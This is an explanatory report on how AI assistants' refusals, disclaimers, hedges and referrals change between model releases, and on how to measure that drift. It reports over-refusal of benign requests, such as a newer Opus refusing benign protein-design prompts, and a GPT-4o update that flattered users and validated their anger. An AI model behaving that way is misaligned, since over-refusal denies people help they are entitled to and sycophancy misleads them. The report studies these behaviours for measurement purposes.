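# How AI Assistants' Refusals, Hedges and Referrals Change Between Model Releases

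## Refusals, disclaimers, hedges and referrals, and what sets them

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude questions they might otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer, a financial adviser or a therapist. The assistant may decline, add a warning, express doubt, recommend a professional or simply answer. How often it does each has changed from one model to the next, and companies have sometimes changed a model's instructions without changing the model itself. They announced some of these changes and left users to notice others.

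OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes an example in which a user says that standing up too quickly makes them dizzy and unable to see, and asks what is wrong. The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public document on how it intends its models to behave, and the company has revised it several times since May 2024. A common cause of these symptoms is orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. An assistant could reply to the user in at least five ways.

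A refusal is a reply that declines to give the help asked for, such as "I can't help with medical questions." If a separate filter blocks the request before the model writes anything, that also counts as a refusal, since the user gets no more help than from a written one.

An assistant could write "I'm not a doctor, but you have orthostatic hypotension." The first four words are a disclaimer, a statement that the assistant is not a qualified professional or that its answer does not replace professional advice.

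A hedge is wording that expresses doubt about the content of an answer, such as "may" in "This may be orthostatic hypotension." People often confuse hedges with disclaimers, which are about the adviser. An answer can include the disclaimer "I'm not a doctor" and still state a diagnosis with full confidence.

A referral is advice to consult a professional, a crisis line or an emergency service. For example, "You have orthostatic hypotension. See your doctor about it" ends with one.

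The last possibility is a plain answer with no hedge, disclaimer or referral, such as "You have orthostatic hypotension". OpenAI gives that sentence as an example of a reply that breaks its rules. The reply it approves of names the condition as the typical explanation, lists some causes, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. That reply has several hedges, one conditional referral and no disclaimer.

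The four behaviours can appear in almost any combination. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, OpenAI rejects a reply that the assistant cannot answer because it is not a licensed financial adviser, which combines a disclaimer with a refusal. When a user speaks of suicide, OpenAI rejects a reply that opens "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and then gives a crisis line. That reply contains a disclaimer and two referrals but offers the person no support. A new model described as "more cautious" may therefore refuse more, disclaim more, hedge more or refer more, and one release can easily raise one of these rates while lowering another.

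Refusals, disclaimers, hedges and referrals are not perfectly independent. A flat refusal contains no claim to hedge, so a model that stops refusing will produce more hedges because it produces more answers. This matters when researchers count these behaviors, especially if they use a judge model, a language model that labels other models' answers. If the judge model has only one label for "caution", its counts won't show when a model has replaced refusals with referrals.

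Refusing the dizziness question would be an over-refusal, the refusal of a request that the assistant could have answered safely. When a request is only partly safe, the usual remedy is a safe completion, a reply that gives as much help as is safe instead of a flat refusal. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI adopted this as the Model Spec's refusal style in September 2025. Safe completions make refusals a little harder to record, because a reply that explains a drug but withholds the dose could be classed as either a refusal or an answer.

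Health, law, finance and mental health are treated separately for three reasons: licensed professionals already give advice in these fields, the stakes are high, and users often cannot check the answers. OpenAI's rules rely on the first reason and call for information short of definitive advice, with a concise disclaimer, a referral, or both. A tenant given bad advice about a lease may find out only in court. In mental health, the user's own judgement may be part of the problem. One of OpenAI's examples is a person who feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots".

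### The layers behind a reply

Between a company's intention and the words on a user's screen lie several layers, and each of them can add or remove a disclaimer.

Refusals, disclaimers, hedges and referrals start with written policy. OpenAI has the Model Spec and more detailed policies beneath it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for a point zero to three months ahead of its present models. A change in the policy affects replies only after it reaches the model through training or instructions.

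OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company takes a base model, which has learned to continue text, and then trains it on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The model learns manner as well as content from these responses. If every example about dizziness ends with a line about seeing a doctor, the model will tend to end its answers that way too.

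Next, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model whose scores are used to train the assistant. Developers can use other signals too. OpenAI's include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. In the stage called reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score based on these signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The weight the developer gives each signal strongly affects the assistant's behavior. For example, if users dislike being told to see a doctor and the developer gives their ratings more weight, referrals will decline, even though nobody wrote a rule against them.

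Training with example answers, ratings and reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Changing what the model learned this way takes more training, which produces a new version.

Developers can rewrite the system prompt without training the model. This is text they place before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its Claude apps. In Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the prompt of 1 September instructs the model to keep disclaimers brief, to note on legal and financial questions that it is not a lawyer or financial advisor, and to suggest a doctor or therapist without diagnosing what a person describes. Another version of Anthropic's prompts contains the same legal and financial instruction at greater length, so new wording does not always mean a new rule.

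The clearest case of instructions changing while the model stayed the same concerns children's medicine. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces three dated prompts for one model. The prompt of 24 July has no section on medicines. By 30 October Anthropic had added one for people who say that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child. It tells the model to ask for the child's age and weight if the person has given neither, and to look up the product's label. If the model cannot find the label, it must not give a dose from memory and must send the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The new section adds a referral and, in some cases, a refusal, but does not cover adult doses. We cannot tell from the prompts how much replies changed in practice, since the model may often have pointed parents to the label already.

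A researcher testing Opus 5 through the API, which lets software send requests directly to a model, would have seen none of this. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the app prompts do not apply there. Businesses that build on the API write their own instructions, so the same model can sound careful in one product and blunt in another.

Filters outside the model form a further layer. Typically a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, reads the conversation and triggers a block, a reminder that the developer inserts for the model to read, or a switch to another model. Anthropic's Fable 5 launched with filters for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and the building of advanced AI, which pass some queries to Opus 5. The company said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and conceded that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. According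 to *Behold Mythos!*, an account of that launch, users now get a notice whenever the system refuses or hands over a prompt. OpenAI's router matters more for the subjects covered here. OpenAI recorded that by October 2025 ChatGPT was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models. That month the company began sending many of them to an updated GPT-5 Instant. A person who had picked one model could therefore be reading another model's reply when a crisis referral mattered most.

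The outermost layer is the product's interface. ChatGPT displays a standing notice to check important facts, and OpenAI describes it as independent of the model's responses. Studies that collect only replies miss this notice, which may remain even after the model stops writing its own disclaimers.

Developers can change prompts, filters and notices overnight. As far as a user can tell, they can change a model's weights overnight too if they have another set ready, but making a new set takes longer. For example, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April 2025 and by Sunday had concluded that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. It changed the system prompt late that night to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

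### Norms, behaviour and drift

A norm is the behaviour a developer intends. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models' behaviour differs from its norms. Training can lag behind changes to the rules. It can accidentally teach the model something that contradicts them. It cannot cover every situation that users bring. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A quotation from the Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted on a given date, but weak evidence of what ChatGPT told users.

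The gap also distorts comparisons over time, because an older model can fail a rule written after it was trained. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec and reports that newer ones comply better, but adds that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against more recent policies.

In this report, drift means a change between releases in an assistant's refusals, disclaimers, hedges or referrals, whether or not the developer intended it. GPT-5.3 Instant is an example of intended drift. When OpenAI released it in March 2026, the company announced that it "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". "Caveats" might mean disclaimers, hedges or both, and a "dead end" is presumably a refusal. The announcement gives no rates for any of them.

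The April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused unintended drift, though more in flattery than in the four behaviours defined above. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI said that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. The model did well on the standard tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Because OpenAI meant to change the model but not to make it more flattering, the label "intended" should apply to particular behaviours rather than to a whole release.

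The lack of an announcement also doesn't show whether a change was deliberate. OpenAI did not announce that update because it expected the effect to be subtle. An unannounced fall in referrals could be a decision, an accident, or a side effect that someone noticed and accepted, and telling these apart usually requires internal company records.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

How developers name and withdraw their models determines whether anyone can still test an old behaviour. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name whose underlying model the developer can replace, so two tests of the same alias a few months apart may test different models. In its API reference, OpenAI tells customers to expect behaviour to change between snapshots and classes these changes as backwards-compatible, though they might disrupt a product that depends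 on a particular referral.

Model names can be misleading about whether a model has changed. According to Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, refers to one fixed snapshot. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing name and releases any update under a new one. In ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and of GPT-5.5 Instant in May without renaming either model.

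Snapshots are also withdrawn eventually. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company withdraws a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI shut down the first GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0314, in March 2026. It scheduled gpt-4-0613 and the last GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot to follow on 23 October, and the first GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December. Models can leave the app and the API at different times. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, while API customers could still call it. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, although Amazon's cloud service and one of Google's set their own retirement dates and may keep a model for longer. If a model's weights are openly published, anyone who has saved a copy can go on running it. For other models, once the last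 host withdraws them, the only evidence of how they answered is the replies people saved.

A surviving snapshot preserves only the weights. To reproduce what a user of the Claude app saw in July 2026, a tester also needs July's system prompt. Anthropic publishes a history of these prompts, which the programmer Simon Willison has turned into a searchable record of changes, including those that came without a new version number. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Fable 5.1's prompt had an instruction to keep disclaimers brief that was not in Fable 5's. The model and the prompt changed together, so a user of the app who noticed shorter disclaimers that week could not have told which was responsible. Running both models through the API with the same prompt would separate the two causes, at least roughly. Willison also concluded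 that important parts of the prompt remain unpublished, after Fable 5.1 described rules for ending a conversation that appear nowhere in the public text. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but those rules must have had some source, and outside testers cannot restore instructions that the developer has never released.

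## How to measure a change from one release to the next

To learn whether a new release gives fewer referrals than the old one, a tester has to pin both versions and give each the same set of prompts under the same conditions, running each prompt several times. The tester then labels refusals, disclaimers, hedges and referrals separately, checks those labels against human judgement, and compares the versions prompt by prompt. A mistake at any of these steps can make a change appear where there was none or hide a real one.

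Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, carried out most of these steps in May 2026 on 19 models, including three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. They tested requests for help with protein design, which are very different from questions about dizziness and leases, and focused more on refusals than on disclaimers or referrals. Their method is still useful here, and we can also learn from its mistakes.

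### Fixing the prompts

Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same task but involve different proteins. The "benign" prompt concerns a harmless human protein, the "borderline" prompt a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" prompt a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism, where the same work could serve research or harm. The team froze the wording before testing any model and checked that length did not differ between the three levels, since a higher refusal rate on the dual-use prompts might otherwise have come from their length.

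A test of personal advice can use this design. One prompt might describe dizziness on standing up, where a referral is optional, and its partner dizziness with chest pain, where a referral is essential. The set needs both kinds of prompt to detect whether a model has stopped sending people to the doctor for minor problems or, more dangerously, for emergencies.

The set also needs prompts on which the model's behaviour can still change measurably. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. One of those sets, XSTest, has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, and the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them. That is at most seven prompts, so even if a new release halved the refusals, only three or four answers would change. On FalseReject, a newer set of the same general kind,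 the models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts, so a change would be much easier to detect.

A test set built from prompts that the old version refused will show fewer refusals on the next run even if the developer has changed nothing, because some refusals are partly luck. Jordan took benign prompts that a model had refused once and gave them to the same model four more times. Opus 5 gave a mixture of refusals and answers on about 10% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15%. These shares depend heavily on how one treats replies that the judges disputed, but the direction of the error is clear. Running the old version on the set again will reveal the error, because its refusals will fall too.

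Finally, a few prompts should have an undisputed right answer. Weidener and colleagues set aside 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, and asked each one five times. Each of the four Claude models refused all 75 times, while Mistral Large 3 refused only once. In an advice test, a description of a heart attack could be one of these prompts. If referrals disappear there too, the tester has found either a serious regression or a fault in the testing software, and should rule out the software first.

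### Pinning the version and the route to it

A snapshot fixes only the model's weights, so a change to the system prompt, filters or interface can still affect the result more than a typical release does.

Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same short system prompt, which described the model as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. They also tested five models with four alternative system prompts on 36 of the test prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro never refused under three of the alternatives, but it refused 86.7% of the time under the fourth, which told it to refuse when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% of the time throughout. A tester who used slightly different system prompts for two releases could therefore find a large change in one developer's model and none in another's.

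The interface matters as much. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a passage of ethnonationalist pseudo-science from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts on the website. Through the API, it gave a score of 25 in all 20 attempts. Someone who tested Opus 4.1 on the website and its successor through the API would have reported that the refusal had disappeared, even if the two models behaved identically.

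Scarso and colleagues conclude that the refusal weakened in the following release, but part of their evidence has this flaw. They cite Opus 4.5 giving a score through the API, where Opus 4.1 had never refused. Their better evidence is that Opus 4.6 gave a score on the website. That comparison holds the interface constant, though it skips a version and rests on a single prompt.

A model's answers can also change without a new release. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave the same passage scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later its scores were between 70 and 75, while its average through the API stayed at 24.8. The developer, xAI, published no official explanation, although Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts. If a new model had come out during those two weeks, anyone comparing scores from before and after would have attributed the whole change to it.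 The remedy is to retest the old version on the same days as the new one, alternating between them, instead of relying on replies saved months earlier.

Weidener and colleagues ran Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in one sweep, which removes differences of date. But Opus 4.5 then answered behind whatever filter Anthropic was applying in May 2026, which may not be the one in use when the model launched. The only way to check is to compare the results with replies saved at launch.

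Services that pass requests on to many developers' models can also affect the scores. Scarso and colleagues started with one such service, OpenRouter, but stopped using it after its scores differed by up to 10 points from those they got by querying the models directly.

### Asking each prompt several times

A model generates text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Weidener and colleagues set it to 0.7 and ran each prompt five times. A temperature of zero reduces the randomness but doesn't eliminate it. At that setting, GPT-5.1 Chat refused Scarso and colleagues' request in 6 of 20 attempts and gave a score in the other 14.

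If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, two runs of that prompt on the same unchanged model will give different results in 42% of cases. Across a few hundred prompts, this produces many apparent changes, with about as many refusals gained as lost, which is the usual sign of sampling noise. Testers can estimate how much noise to expect by running the old version twice and comparing the results.

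Filters can be erratic too. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the Chinese developer Moonshot's filter passed one long prompt twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. To find the passages responsible, the experimenters treated a prompt as blocked after a single block, but as allowed only after three passes in a row. That rule suits such a search, but it would overestimate how often users meet a block.

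With five replies per prompt, the tester must decide what counts as the result. Weidener and colleagues used the most common label of the five. This is simple and fairly stable, but a model that goes from five refusals to three still counts as refusing, so the number of refusals is worth recording too.

### Labelling the four behaviours separately

Each reply needs a separate yes-or-no label for refusal, disclaimer, hedge and referral. Weidener and colleagues instead sorted replies into five classes, from full compliance to no usable response. Their "partial compliance" class covers replies that leave out something substantial and add hedges or caveats. On a medical question, that class would include both a safe completion that withholds a dose and a nearly full answer with a disclaimer. If a new release replaced one with the other, the reply's class would not change.

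Definitions also have to stay the same. Weidener and colleagues define their main measure, strict refusal, in three ways across the paper, depending on whether it includes indirect refusals, unusable replies or both. The three definitions give similar results over the whole test, between 30.2% and 31.5%, but the choice of definition made a large difference in their follow-up, described below.

The easiest way to label replies is to search them for phrases such as "I can't help with". Jordan compared this method with labels from two judge models. Phrase-matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against 20.9% with the judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against 11.5%, because Opus 5 tended to refuse in a conversational tone. A developer who changed only how a model opens its replies could therefore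 appear to have changed how often it refuses.

Checking flagged replies by hand can reveal which ones were flagged wrongly, but not which refusals the filter missed. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) audited a phrase filter and found that 63 of the 67 flagged replies were real refusals. The other four had the phrase in the middle of a substantive answer. The paper also reports that the filter missed one reply because of the style of its apostrophe. A search for "I'm not a doctor" could fail in the same way.

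### Filters, written refusals and what remains

Filter blocks and written refusals both count as refusals, but they need separate columns, because the developer can change one without the other.

Jordan separated filter blocks from written refusals by reading the stop reasons and error codes returned with each API reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts that look harmful but that its makers classify as benign, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5 and the model refused a further 6.2% in writing. The filter therefore accounted for about three quarters of its over-refusals. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of written refusals of the six models, but the third-highest rate of refusals when filter blocks were included.

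A provider's filter can make one release look very different from the last. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, provider filters blocked 206 of Claude Fable 5's 600 attempts and 585 of the 600 by its successor, Fable 5.1. On the few puzzles that reached it, Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A leaderboard that counted blocks as wrong answers would have shown a sharp drop in ability.

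Leaving out the refused prompts causes a different error, because refusals are not random. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a test of whether models can screen genetic sequences for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 declined 57 of 100 toxin-like sequences and 37 of 100 harmless ones. Its accuracy on the rest was therefore measured on a different and probably easier set than the full test. Similarly, if the new version answers delicate questions that the old one refused, and adds disclaimers to those answers, the share of answers with a disclaimer goes up even when every answer that both versions gave is unchanged. It is best to report each rate twice, over all prompts and over those that both versions answered.

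In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave 726 prompts written to provoke harmful replies to eight models that accept both text and images. Four of the models were successors to the other four. People rated each reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, and refusals scored 1. The share of ratings above 1 rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, which looks like a decline in safety.

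The raters also scored plain refusals, such as "I can't help with that", which made up 62.8% of the ratings for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5. Without the refusals, harmful ratings fall from 52% of the total for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5. Even so, we can't conclude that GPT-5 handled the same requests better, because GPT-4o's figure covers only the prompts it didn't refuse, and nobody knows what it would have written for the others.

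The size of the drop in refusals is doubtful because the raters changed along with the models. Seventeen people rated the first generation and twelve others rated the second. OpenAI was moving from flat refusals to safe completions around that time, and the two groups may have drawn the line between a refusal and a harmless reply in different places. Giving the second group a sample of the old replies, mixed in with the new ones, would have settled whether they did. Ford and colleagues also attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to high refusal rates, but their own counts do not support this. Plain refusals made up 12.9% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and about 1.4% for Sonnet 4.5, far below GPT-4o and both of Alibaba's Qwen models.

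### Checking the judge against people

Few testers can have people read thousands of replies, so they use a judge model and have people check a sample of its labels. The checkers should not see the judge's labels before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this biases the human labels towards that verdict.

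Overall agreement is a poor summary of the results. If only 5% of replies contain a referral, a judge that never reports one agrees with people 95% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of real referrals that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of replies without a referral that it labels correctly.

An invented example shows what they do to a comparison. Suppose that 50% of the old version's replies contain a referral and 40.9% of the new version's do, a true fall of 9.1 points. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. It misses very little, but it reports a referral in 40% of the replies that have none, perhaps because it counts any mention of a doctor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate and the one that the judge reports:

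observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

For the old version this comes to 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50, or 67.5%. For the new one it is 0.95 × 0.409 + 0.40 × 0.591, or 62.5%. The rate measured with the judge therefore falls by 5 points. Both measured rates are too high, and the change between them is too small because each point of real change moves the measured rate by only 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55 of a point.

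The relation also works backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Applying the correction to 67.5% and 62.5% recovers 50% and 40.9%. But dividing by 0.55 also makes the sampling error about 1.8 times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge's labels carry no information and no correction can help.

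Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and weak ones if people have labelled few examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one dataset rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers a better example. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. People labelled 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then recalculated their result 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity within their margins of error. The spread of those results gave an interval that allows for GPT-5.4's mistakes. A study of drift could do the same with prompts in place of papers.

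All of this assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on both versions, which is the least reliable assumption in a study of drift. Say the new version writes longer replies that mention doctors more often without recommending one, and the judge's specificity on them drops from 0.60 to 0.50. The observed rate for the new version is then 68.4%, and a true fall of 9.1 points appears as a rise of almost one point. People therefore have to label a sample of replies from each version, and the tester should calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

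Something similar happened to Weidener and colleagues. They normally used three judge models and took the majority label, but they had to replace two of the three for the follow-up with different system prompts. One replacement, Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of replies unusable, although many were long technical answers. When the team counted unusable replies as refusals, DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse 93.3% of the time with no system prompt and 77.2% with the prompt that told it to refuse when in doubt, so the cautious prompt appeared to reduce refusals. When unusable replies were excluded, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, an increase, as expected. The problem was visible in the raw labels, because the other two judges had labelled only 17.3% and 10.5% of the same replies unusable.

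### Comparing the same prompts

Once the labels are reliable, the comparison takes only a few steps. Suppose the old version gave a referral on 200 of 400 prompts.

| | New version refers | New version does not refer |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refers | 170 | 30 |
| Old version does not refer | 12 | 188 |

The new version lost the referral on 30 prompts and gained one on 12, for a net fall of 18 prompts, or 4.5 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 42 prompts that changed, because the other 358 provide no information about the direction of change. With the usual correction for small counts, the statistic is (|30 − 12| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 289 ÷ 42 = 6.88, which gives a p-value of about 0.009. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about nine times in a thousand. The 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly 1.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

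Ignoring the pairing loses most of this evidence. A standard test that treats 200 out of 400 and 182 out of 400 as results from two different sets of questions gives a p-value of about 0.20, and the tester would probably report no change.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this corrected form when at least 25 pairs differ, and an exact binomial test when fewer do. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) instead uses a one-sided exact test, which is more sensitive and suits its purpose of checking whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. Referrals can drift in either direction, so a two-sided test is safer unless the tester named the direction beforehand.

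The number of tests matters too. Four behaviours in four fields make 16 comparisons, and if nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. The simplest protection is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.003. The fall in referrals, with a p-value of 0.009, no longer passes. That p-value is still good evidence if the tester set out to study referrals, but it is rather weak if the tester picked them out as the most interesting of 16 results.

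Weidener and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the three versions of Opus, whose refusal rates were as follows.

| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By majority label, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Noise would have moved some prompts in each direction, so the 23-to-0 split is very strong evidence of a real change. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, so the new refusals narrowed the gap between the treatment of dual-use and benign requests, from 66.7 points to 23.4.

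The published test, though, counts attempts rather than prompts. It compares 112 new refusals with one reversal and gets a statistic of 107. Five answers to one prompt are not independent pieces of evidence. Counting prompts gives a statistic of about 21, which still easily supports the conclusion. In the invented example, counting each changed prompt five times would raise the statistic from 6.88 to almost 38 and make a moderately convincing result look overwhelming.

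It is less clear what changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. On the 15 requests that every model should refuse, all of the Claude models' refusals came from a filter, as did the great majority in the follow-up. In the main test, 99.8% of their refusals carried the same reason, safety policy. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 attempts. One filter in front of both would explain this more easily than two separately trained models making nearly identical decisions. The new refusals may therefore reflect a stricter filter on Opus 4.7 rather than a more cautious model. Weidener and colleagues accept that their figures describe Anthropic's whole service and leave the cause to a later test that would separate filter blocks from refusals written by the model, as Jordan did for Opus 5.

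## Health questions: the record since 2022

Researchers have measured disclaimers, referrals and emergency advice in health answers, but rarely all three on the same models. The longest series covers disclaimers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave the same medical questions and images to models that five developers had released since 2022. The only 2022 model added a disclaimer to 26.3% of its answers to the questions, while the 2025 models averaged 0.97%. For images, the average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

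### Disclaimers on questions and images

The 500 questions came from popular web searches and from symptom checkers such as WebMD's, with 100 each on symptoms and their treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. The 1,500 images were mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions, 500 of each, and came with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Between late February and mid-April 2025, the team ran every question and image three times on each model through its API. The paper lists 17 models for the questions and 15 for the images, counting two releases of GPT-4 Turbo separately.

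Sharma and colleagues searched the replies for variations of phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and also reviewed replies by hand. They deliberately left out advice to see a doctor, so their figures cover disclaimers and exclude referrals. These are the rates they give for answers to questions:

| Developer | Answers with a disclaimer, oldest model first |
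|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, GPT-4.5 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| xAI | Grok Beta 6%, Grok 3 0% |

How often a model added a disclaimer depended heavily on the subject of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health, 27.3% on symptoms, 13.7% on emergencies, 9.6% on test results and only 0.3% on drugs, where a wrong answer can be dangerous. Mental health accounted for about three fifths of its disclaimers and much of the later decline. By 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added disclaimers only to answers about symptoms, and Gemini 2.0 Flash only to those about symptoms and mental health. The next section covers mental health in a larger audit of 41 models.

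OpenAI's image results are the most detailed series. On mammograms, the disclaimer rate fell from 34% for the 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to 24.1% for a 2024 version. For GPT-4o, it fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version. A business that used GPT-4o through an alias could have lost all of these disclaimers in six months without changing the model name in its software.

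Google's models are an exception. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers on mammograms, 26% on skin images and 68.8% on chest X-rays. The chest X-ray rate was up from 54.1% for its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Models that read the images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers. The correlation was −0.64 over all images (p = 0.010) and −0.70 for mammograms (p = 0.004). For skin images and chest X-rays it was about −0.47 and not statistically significant. These correlations compare whole models, and newer models are usually both more accurate and less likely to add disclaimers, so release date alone could explain the relation. The correlations also don't show whether a given model leaves out the disclaimer when its answer is right, which is what would matter to a patient.

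Models added disclaimers more often for images of pneumonia, malignant skin conditions and suspicious mammograms than for normal or benign images (p = 0.023), which is some evidence that they responded to what was in the image. GPT-4 Turbo's disclaimer rate reached 52% on mammograms in the most suspicious category. The questions did not show this pattern, as models added fewer disclaimers for emergencies than for everyday symptoms.

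### How much of the decline holds up

Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for questions and reported an annual fall of 8.1 percentage points, with an R² of 0.944 and a p-value of 0.028. All three figures can be reproduced from the four yearly averages (26.3%, 12.4%, 7.5% and 0.97%), so the thousands of answers behind those averages add nothing to the test. The fitted line is already slightly below zero in 2025, so it cannot be used to predict later years.

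Each year also has a different mix of models. The 2022 average comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and without that model the annual fall shrinks to 5.7 points. The model's 2022 date is also doubtful, because a test in 2025 could only use a version that OpenAI was still serving then.

The 2024 average depends almost entirely on Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the nine models of that year count equally, the average without it is about 1.3%, close to the 2025 figure. This would mean that most models had already stopped adding disclaimers by 2024, and that the apparent drop the following year comes mainly from one Google model replacing another. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash may also contain an error. Sharma and colleagues report disclaimers on 99% of its answers about test results, which alone would make the average across 17 models at least 5.8%, but they report an average of 5.2% for that subject.

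The headline 2025 figure for images, 1.05%, has a bigger problem, because the paper's detailed results give an average of roughly 10% across the four models in that group. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on skin images, at 3.1%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 41% over the three kinds of image. The published figure is close to the average for Claude alone. By the detailed results, the rate of disclaimers on images fell by about half between 2023 and 2025.

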